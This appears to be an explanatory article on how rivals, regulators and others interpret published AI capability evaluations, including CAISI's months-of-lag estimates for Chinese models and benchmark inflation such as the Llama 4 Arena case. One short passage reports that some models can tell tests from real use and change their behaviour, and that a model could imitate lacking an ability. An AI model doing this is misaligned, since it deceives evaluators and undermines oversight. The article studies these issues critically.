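# How rivals and regulators interpret published AI capability evaluations

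## What published capability evaluations are and who reads them

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, as distinct from what its developer permits or what the model tends to do unprompted. For example, a chatbot that refuses every request for malicious software may still be able to write it. AI companies, government institutes, research groups and ranking websites all publish evaluation results, and people who had no part in the testing act on them. Most attention goes to frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time. Outsiders have little other information about these models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the AI companies themselves.

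### Benchmarks and tests for danger

Most published results come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so readers can compare the scores of different models. GPQA-Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran it and eight other benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (its developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run and modify it). DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it distinguishes models poorly. The same three models were further apart on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, with scores of 44%, 60% and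 78%.

Tests for dangerous capabilities often have the same form as other capability tests. CAISI's cyberattack benchmark contains 285 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them. The difference is that people compare the score with a capability threshold, a level of tested capability at which a company policy or a law imposes extra duties. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one common shortcut. The developer checks whether a new model scores consistently lower on, for example, biology benchmarks than an older model that it already judged safe enough to release. This saves work, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier judgement.

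Safeguards are measures that stop users from drawing on a model's dangerous abilities, so they also interfere with tests of those abilities. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The resulting score can describe a model that the public will never use. This difference matters less for an open-weight model, because anyone with the parameters can train the safeguards away.

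### Who publishes

Developers publish the most capability evaluations. They usually release a new model with a system card, a document reporting test results, risks and safeguards. They have far more access to the model than anyone else, and also the most at stake in how the results look.

Governments have their own testing bodies. CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after a presidential order that agencies stop using the words "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware describes in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The mandate on the CAISSI page covers two quite different jobs: finding national security risks in commercial models, and assessing adversaries' systems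 and the state of international competition. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* surveys agents, key areas of risk, safeguards and open-source models. Companies publish some of the institute's other findings in their system cards.

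Independent evaluators form a third group, and they measure different things. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is best known for its "time horizon". It paid software experts to carry out programming tasks, timed them, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes the experts, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR also writes reports on single models, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen of them. Twelve are labelled "Partnership", and the other three, which had no company involvement, all concern Chinese models. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies give it free usage and the access it depends on. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that evaluators have to stay on good terms with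 the companies because the access is voluntary.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic calculates its own version with internal benchmarks added, as *Over eight months of progress in two* explains, so scores from the two indexes can't be compared directly. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the company Artificial Analysis, describes an index of nine evaluations in which knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each count for a quarter. Another publisher could reasonably choose different weights and rank the same models differently.

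On Arena, a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. A statistical model for paired comparisons turns these votes into a ranking. The ranking measures which answers people like, which overlaps with capability but is not the same. According to Arena's *FAQ*, companies also test unreleased variants there under codenames, and the business supports itself by selling evaluations to customers that include AI developers.

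### Elicitation and contamination

The same model can earn very different scores on the same tasks, depending on the prompts, tools, computing budget and training used to bring out its best performance. Evaluators call these methods elicitation. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a problem into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, keeping the best of many attempts, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Such techniques can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times the computing power in training.

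Even on routine benchmarks, scores depend on how the model is tested. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and the amount of text it lets a model generate. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, treats a capability claim that leaves out how the model's abilities were elicited as a claim only about the configuration tested. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes putting as much effort into elicitation as a motivated bad actor would, but concedes that further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of effort remains an open question.

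Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, while contamination, the presence of test tasks or answers in its training data, makes it look more capable because it can recall answers instead of working them out. The usual defence against contamination is a held-out benchmark, whose tasks the owner keeps private. Two of the nine benchmarks in the DeepSeek evaluation were held out. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 and 17 percentage points on those two, compared with 5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would harder tasks on the held-out benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro also trailed by about 14 points on the cyberattack benchmark, which CAISI does not list as held out, so the scores alone are not enough to identify the cause.

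### Why a pass proves more than a failure

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to reach the payroll server on a simulated company network, giving it only a command line and thirty minutes. The model fails all twenty attempts, and the evaluator publishes a score of zero. A month later, a hobbyist gives the same model a network scanner, a file for notes and four hours, and it reaches the server on the third attempt. The zero correctly described what the model could do under the evaluator's conditions, but anyone who took it to mean that the model could not break into networks was already wrong when the score was published.

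A success shows that the model can do at least what was tested, unless it relied on a leaked answer or a loophole in the scoring. A failure by itself sets no upper bound on the model's abilities. Many varied, well-funded attempts that all fail make the ability less likely, but this inference always assumes that nobody has missed a better method. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that protective measures must therefore cover more than the demonstrated abilities, by a margin that the tests cannot determine.

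More effort by the tester does not always help. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues mathematically that a sufficiently discerning model can exactly reproduce the behaviour of a model that lacks an ability, so a safety argument based on behaviour alone has to assume that the model is cooperating. The proof does not address how often models do this, but some of the abilities it would require already exist. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that some models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

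### Released models and the ones behind them

Published results mostly describe models that customers can use, while companies hold stronger ones they have not released. METR provided the clearest look at the difference when it spent eleven weeks of 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's analysis covered three recent models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October and were still unreleased when the report came out on 5 November.

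Anthropic's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model put the company's progress at 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR included newer, internal models and estimated 1.9 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are statistically compatible. The added models matter more for the shape of the trend. The blogger TheZvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue from the public models alone for a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and an unchanged pace otherwise, but that the internal models rule this out. Few outsiders can check, since Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, in part because it might help other developers go faster.

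### Who reads the results

Competing developers want to know how far ahead or behind they are, and whether a rival has found a method worth copying. OpenAI and Anthropic have also fought to outdo each other's time-horizon scores, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Governments want to know how dangerous the models are and how foreign rivals compare, the two interests in CAISI's mandate, and they may have to use a single score for both. Investors want to know whether progress will continue long enough to repay the hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres and chips. Executives in other industries read the same charts for hints about which departments they could automate, and the public reads them for hints about jobs and safety. Nearly all of these readers have used METR's time-horizon chart, although its tasks cover only programming and AI research.

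### From test to response

Five steps lead from a model's performance to someone's reaction to it: the test, the choice of what to publish, the summary, the interpretation and the response. Each step can introduce a different error.

During testing, evaluators can mismeasure a model's capabilities because of weak elicitation, contamination or haste. Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of the weeks they used to get, often through a single connection that they share with other testers and that cuts them off at a usage cap.

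The selection of benchmarks can mislead even when every number is right. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results, found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Summaries of an evaluation can omit its uncertainty. METR's central estimate was that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, but Infobae reported only the doubling in its headline. The low end of that range would be a modest speedup, while the high end would mean doing a year's work in four months.

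Misinterpretation happens when readers take a result as evidence for something the test did not measure. After METR introduced the time horizon in 2025, many people took it as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* tried to correct that reading. A year later, Mythos reached about sixteen hours on the same chart, which caused new alarm. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the figure meant 50% success on software tasks and that the curve for 80% success was much lower. Publishers can also read too much into their own results. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but METR (2026), as outside reviewer, judged that the company's report did not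 adequately support this conclusion. Scholars of conflict use the term misperception for mistaken beliefs about a rival's capability or intentions.

The response can go wrong even if every earlier step went right, because decision-makers may act on something other than the results. CAISI appears to have tested Mythos days before the US government forced the model offline in 2026, but according to Transformer, the results had little influence on the decision.

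## How test scores are turned into a lead measured in months

On 1 May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. The tests don't measure time, so CAISI first combined their results into one ability score per model, then worked out when American models had reached DeepSeek V4 Pro's score. The result is a capability lag, the time between a leading model's release and the release of a rival's model that matches it on a given set of tests. Both steps of the calculation involve choices, and on other sets of tests the same model was only about two months behind.

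### The nine tests

DeepSeek V4 Pro took nine benchmarks in five domains. CAISI reported these scores, in percent, for it and two American models:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
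| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| All | Combined ability score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

PortBench is the more secret of the two held-out tests, because CAISI built it and keeps the tasks private. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, and CAISI used its "semi-private" set, which a few outside parties may have seen.

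On the software and cyber tests, the models worked as agents that could run commands, look at the results and try again. An agent with more time tends to solve more, so CAISI fixed the budgets at one million "weighted tokens" on PortBench and the cyber test, and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese open-weight model, gives the weights: output counts in full, unique input at 23% and total input at 2%. Every model also used the same agent software.

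CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings. It then reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty installation. The 32% on the cyber test is less certain than the other entries in the table because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and estimated the overall score statistically.

### One ability score per model

To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed from Item Response Theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. If many students answer many questions, the pattern of right and wrong answers reveals both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats the AI models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. The probability p that a model solves a task is

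p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. A computer then searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit all the recorded results. Models need not have taken exactly the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them. CAISI could therefore put 35 models and 16 benchmarks on one chart, although DeepSeek V4 Pro took only nine of the tests.

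The formula is easier to interpret as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. Using the formula therefore means assuming that a stronger model has the same advantage in odds over a weaker one on every task, whether the task is solving a geometry problem or breaking into a computer system.

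CAISI publishes the models' abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. For a difference of D points, the ratio of the odds is 10^(D/400). GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times DeepSeek's (10^(460/400)). On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek's odds are 1 to 14, a success rate of about 7%. On an easy task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, DeepSeek succeeds about 88% of the time. Opus 4.6 is only 199 points ahead of DeepSeek, which gives it about three times the odds. On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, DeepSeek succeeds about 24% of the time. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals. If the errors for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek are independent, the true ratio of their odds is probably between 11 and 18.

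GPT-5.5's perfect score on OTIS-AIME-2025 makes its odds infinite, so that benchmark gives no usable ratio. Among the other benchmarks in the table, the largest difference in odds is about fivefold, on the cyber test. These differences fall short of fourteenfold mainly because averaging compresses them. If GPT-5.5 solved half of a benchmark's tasks 99% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, it would score about 75%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with fourteenfold lower odds on each task, would score about 47%, and the odds calculated from these two averages differ by only a little over threefold. The actual scores on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are similar to these. Anyone who compares only the averages will underestimate how often the weaker model fails on the hard tasks.

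### From a score to a date

CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and draws one straight trend line for American frontier models and another for Chinese ones. According to the GLM-5.2 assessment, a model counts as frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model from its country. The lines start with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model to reason at length before answering. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, roughly eight months. Comparing individual models gives nearly the same lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight and a half months earlier on 7 August 2025.

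The lead in months can depend on the method used to calculate it, because companies release models in steps and a rival's score usually falls between two of them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes three methods: compare the rival with the next American model above it, compare it with the next one below, or compare fitted trend lines. The choice matters most when progress has been flat. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 and GPT-5.1, which came out three months later, scored 149.7. A Chinese model that scored 150 could be matched to either one, so its lag would be uncertain by three months even without measurement error.

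All these methods measure a backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. This lag doesn't depend on how far the leader has advanced since then. If an American company released a model twice as far ahead tomorrow, DeepSeek V4 Pro would still match GPT-5, and the lag found by matching models would be unchanged. A forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the level of today's best model. Estimating it requires a forecast, and the result is often longer. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview about eleven months after its April release, with a 90% range of roughly nine to fourteen months. The backward-looking estimate from the same trend lines was six months.

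### Two months or eight

DeepSeek's own selection of tests implied a lag of about two months, because it put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found a similar lag of 2.2 months, with V4 Pro level with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That was the smallest lag on record for open-weight models by that measure. UK AISI's cyber tests implied longer lags. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that V4 Pro matched a five-month-old American model on short tasks, but did worse than one nearly seven months old on a simulated corporate network.

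In CAISI's table, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and was far behind only on the cyber test and the two held-out tests. A suite made up mostly of mathematics tests would have put it ahead of Opus 4.6, which had been out for less than three months.

The mathematics lead is weak evidence. PUMaC 2024 has 55 problems, so one percentage point is about half a problem. Small changes in method can also shift such scores by more than the differences between models. In its July report, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, supplies for mathematics, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

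The estimated lag also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI weights the five domains equally and divides each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. Among the nine tests that V4 Pro took, ARC-AGI-2 therefore counts as much as the three mathematics tests combined, and the two held-out tests make up 30% of the total. One argument for this weighting is that the mathematics tests are nearly saturated and hardly distinguish the models. But someone who cared mainly about office work or science would choose different weights and get a different lag.

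The difference between public and private tests also appears outside CAISI's work. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment runs a private machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML. For *How far behind are open models*, he and his colleagues collected results from 17 benchmarks and set thresholds on each, usually every five percentage points. They measured the lag from when the first closed model, one available only through its developer's service, crossed a threshold to when the first open-weight model did. The recent lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. Restricting the comparison to Chinese open-weight models made little difference after mid-2024.

 

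Contamination or training towards public tests would produce this pattern, but the private figure may be somewhat too high. Tveit Ihle and colleagues note that private testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosts to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host lowers the score. OpenAI has also had access to part of one private benchmark, FrontierMath, which could inflate closed models' scores. Some results do not fit the pattern. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind on WeirdML and a year behind on SimpleBench, a private test of common sense. But it beat GPT-5.5, then two months old, on a new exam of office tasks that it could not have trained for. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did poorly on CAISI's public cyber benchmark.

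CAISI's estimates depend on which tests it uses. In July it found GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.2, a lag of about six months. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in either direction, on the seven non-cyber tests that both took, and did better on the shared cyber test, with 39% against V4 Pro's estimated 32%. Yet CAISI had matched V4 Pro to GPT-5, which came out four months before GPT-5.2. Between the two evaluations, CAISI added a second cyber test, and ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests, is missing from the GLM-5.2 results. The fall in the estimated lag from eight months to six is therefore weak evidence that China was catching up. Artificial Analysis did find a clear improvement, from 44 points for V4 Pro to 51 for GLM-5.2, in *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026).

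The two best-known private indexes also give different leads. scaling01 placed the Chinese model Kimi K3 about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, based on a preliminary estimate of its score. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's index uses Item Response Theory, as CAISI does, and also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

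### Why percentages do not convert into months

Stanford's 2026 AI Index described the gap between the best American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the American lead was 2.7% in March, weeks before CAISI measured a lag of eight months. Both figures can be right, because the percentage is the difference between two models' scores on the same day, while the lag is the time between the dates on which they reach the same score. Converting one to the other requires knowing how fast the leading score is rising. A 2.7% lead equals less than three months if that score rises by 1% a month, and nine months if it rises by 0.3% a month.

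*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this conversion properly by putting models from many benchmarks on one scale. It finds that the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or a little over four months of progress at that rate. But the number of months that a given score gap represents changes when progress comes in jumps. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged by four months and eight index points on average. It compares those eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

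Percentage differences are also arbitrary when the scale has no natural zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability score is 37% lower than GPT-5.5's. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the difference to 20% without changing any predicted success rate. The AI Index's 2025 comparison used ratings from Arena, where visitors vote for the better answer, and these have no natural zero either. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites that edition's figures, which put the American lead at 9.3% in January 2024 and 1.7% in February 2025. If the two editions measured the lead the same way, the 2.7% lead of March 2026 was slightly larger than the lead a year earlier.

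Other percentages vary just as much. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) calculated the gap with three metrics in March and got results from 1.4% to 6.8%. In June, Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 scored about 17% higher than GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Hindustan Times, and GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the same index. Mozilla has published the gap in both percentage points and months. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's July estimate that open-weight models trailed by an average of 3.3 percentage points. By September, Mozilla had calculated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's time horizons. A reader who sees only the 3.3-point figure will probably think the race is much closer.

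### Objections to CAISI's method

The tests that count most against DeepSeek are also the hardest for outsiders to check. Only CAISI can run PortBench. Its main answer is that it committed to the suite beforehand, so it could not drop tests that DeepSeek did well on, though the suite may still have happened to favor American models from the start. CAISI also promised fuller descriptions of PortBench and of its statistical method, and the July report gave some of the detail on the method. Outsiders can partly check CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 results against the official scores that the ARC Prize Foundation publishes. A reader of the analysis by Tveit Ihle and colleagues noted that the official scores were about six points higher than CAISI's for both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. CAISI says that it averages the tasks differently, and an equal shift for both models fits that explanation. The reader had no official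 score for DeepSeek V4 Pro to compare.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputed CAISI's trend rather than its single result. CAISI's chart showed the American lead widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it roughly steady. The article suggested that CAISI might have a political agenda, but the two measures use different tests and weights, which is enough to produce the disagreement.

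A more technical complaint is that one number cannot represent several abilities. In the simple version of Item Response Theory that CAISI uses, a model's ability estimate depends on how many tasks it solves, not which ones, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* explains. CAISI gives some tasks more weight than others, but the estimate still depends only on the weighted total. A model that excels at mathematics and is poor at hacking can therefore get the same score as one with the opposite profile, although a security official would want to treat them very differently. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model instead of one. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adds that statisticians designed the standard methods for human testing, and that AI benchmark data often departs from those conditions.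 CAISI's chart, for example, had only 35 test-takers.

CAISI defends the simple version as easy to understand and good at predicting results. It has also partly separated the abilities. The July report fits a second statistical model to the cyber tests alone, and there GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6, which was four months old, instead of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. But splitting the data leaves less of it for each estimate. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on a single benchmark, and that score had a wider margin of error than the others.

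The evaluation's cost claim depends heavily on which model DeepSeek V4 Pro is compared with. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. This is a reasonable comparison for a customer who wants the cheapest model of about that quality. It cannot show how much a customer would save by switching from Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5, because the filter removed the expensive models. CAISI also left both held-out tests out of the cost comparison, because its cost method could not yet handle PortBench's partial scores and the GPT-5.4 mini run on ARC-AGI-2 had technical trouble.

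CAISI avoided a common mistake by comparing the full cost of solving a task instead of the price per token. Some Chinese models write far more text to reach the same answer. Hindustan Times cites a study in which a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as its OpenAI rival.

### Estimates in late 2026

By early December 2026, estimates of the lag ranged from about two months to about seven, and one forecast went up to nine. The lower figures come mostly from general indexes. The machine-learning engineer Sebastian Raschka used a fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index to keep changes in the tests from distorting the comparison over time. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises the results. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days before Kimi's weights. Most other major open-weight models had been two to six months behind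 at release. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because a month had passed without a better open-weight release. An estimate made on the day of a Chinese launch will therefore nearly always look better for China than one made a few weeks later.

Raschka's precaution was sensible. On 1 September the best open-weight model was two to three points behind the leading closed models on the main Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Artificial Analysis then changed the set of tests. In late November *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 18 points. New models account for some of the increase, but the two published gaps alone aren't enough to work out how much.

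Chinese estimates are at the low end. Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that the gap had narrowed to two or three months. The same article cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the American lead at 15% early in the year and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

Cyber tests still show a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. UK AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI was less certain of the seven-month figure, which came from simulated networks, because it had fewer scenarios to test. Ahmed's nine-month figure is a forecast of how far Chinese models may fall behind. It assumes that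 American limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) will slow Chinese developers.

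## Why results are overstated

Many of the scores that readers compare come from companies that profit when the scores are high. Topping a well-known ranking helps a developer win customers, raise money and attract researchers who want to work on the best systems. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls benchmarks an "important lever for marketing". Politicians listen to top-ranked companies, and governments enjoy the prestige when those companies are from their own country. Even an alarming result can make a model look impressive, which is why some critics dismissed the warnings about Anthropic's Mythos as hype.

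A company can overstate its results without publishing a false number. It decides which tests to run, how to run them and which runs to report, and readers usually see only the outcome of those decisions.

### Choices that raise a score

Different companies' models are good at different things, so a company can look stronger than it is by reporting only the tests that suit its models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicted each model's result on each test from a single ability score, then checked where the predictions were wrong. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. DeepSeek's choice of tests made V4 Pro look closer to the frontier than CAISI's choice did.

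Allowing repeated attempts also raises scores. Suppose a model solves a task on 20% of its attempts. If the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts any success as a pass, the model passes 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). The higher figure is useful to a programmer whose software can automatically pick out the attempt that works, but it would mislead a lawyer who needs the first draft to be right.

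Luck can add a few points to a score even under fixed rules. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on it with various prompts and randomness settings, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A company that tried all the settings and published the best result would benefit from that luck.

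Developers often compare their models with rivals' under unequal conditions. On SWE-bench Verified, according to Epoch AI, changing the software that operates the agent shifts GPT-5's result by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. If a developer tunes this software for its own model but copies a rival's score from elsewhere, the comparison partly reflects the software. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 randomly sampled technical reports on open-weight models and found that only 8 reran the competing models under one setup. Two language models classified the reports, so some individual judgements may be wrong, but they agreed well on whether competing models had been rerun.

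The number of tasks can differ too. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of technical trouble. If a model scored 70% on those 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 67%.

Readers may also not know who paid for a test. OpenAI promoted o3 in late 2024 partly on its score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark built by Epoch AI. *The Benchmark Trap* says that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, that the two organisations kept this secret until the o3 announcement, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but anyone who assumed FrontierMath was independent of the companies it tested was missing an important fact.

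### Llama 4 and the hidden entries on Arena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on the voting site Arena, which put it second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta earned that score with a version tuned for conversation, which the public could not download. The released version ranked 32nd when Arena added it, according to *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

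Meta had disclosed the difference in its announcement, which the independent researcher Simon Willison reproduced and which attributes the score to "an experimental chat version". Few readers noticed. Willison told The Verge that he was kicking himself for not reading the small print (*Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, 2025). Although Meta had not broken an explicit rule, Arena said that the company should have been clearer, and Arena tightened its own policies.

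Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to found a competing company, but the Arena entry is consistent with his account.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how developers had used Arena before releasing their models. It combined records of 2 million votes with its own samples of live contests from January to March 2025. It found 27 unreleased variants from Meta in those samples, all tested shortly before the Llama 4 launch, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. A developer could test many variants, release its favourite and leave the other scores unpublished.

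Every Arena score depends partly on luck because it rests on a limited number of votes, so the highest of several scores tends to be a lucky one. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

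The 17-point difference between the identical copies is well within their margins of error of about 20 points either way. But if these are 95% intervals, picking the best of 27 identical entries would overstate their true score by about 20 points on average.

Arena, then called LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test variants in advance, that it published scores only for publicly released models, and that new votes after release correct for lucky scores. It calculated that choosing the best of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage then shrinks towards zero. It also objected that the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* used an arbitrary amount of variation between models. The simulation is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because *The Leaderboard Illusion*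 puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

New votes remove only the part of a score that came from luck, however. If voters really prefer one variant, it keeps its advantage after release, whether or not it is better at anything else. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Willison objects that letting companies hide their other scores rewards them for gaming the ranking. Llama 4 illustrates his concern, because tuning for conversation apparently raised its rank by about thirty places. LMArena did agree to mark a score as provisional if the developer has tested more than ten models in parallel, until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes.

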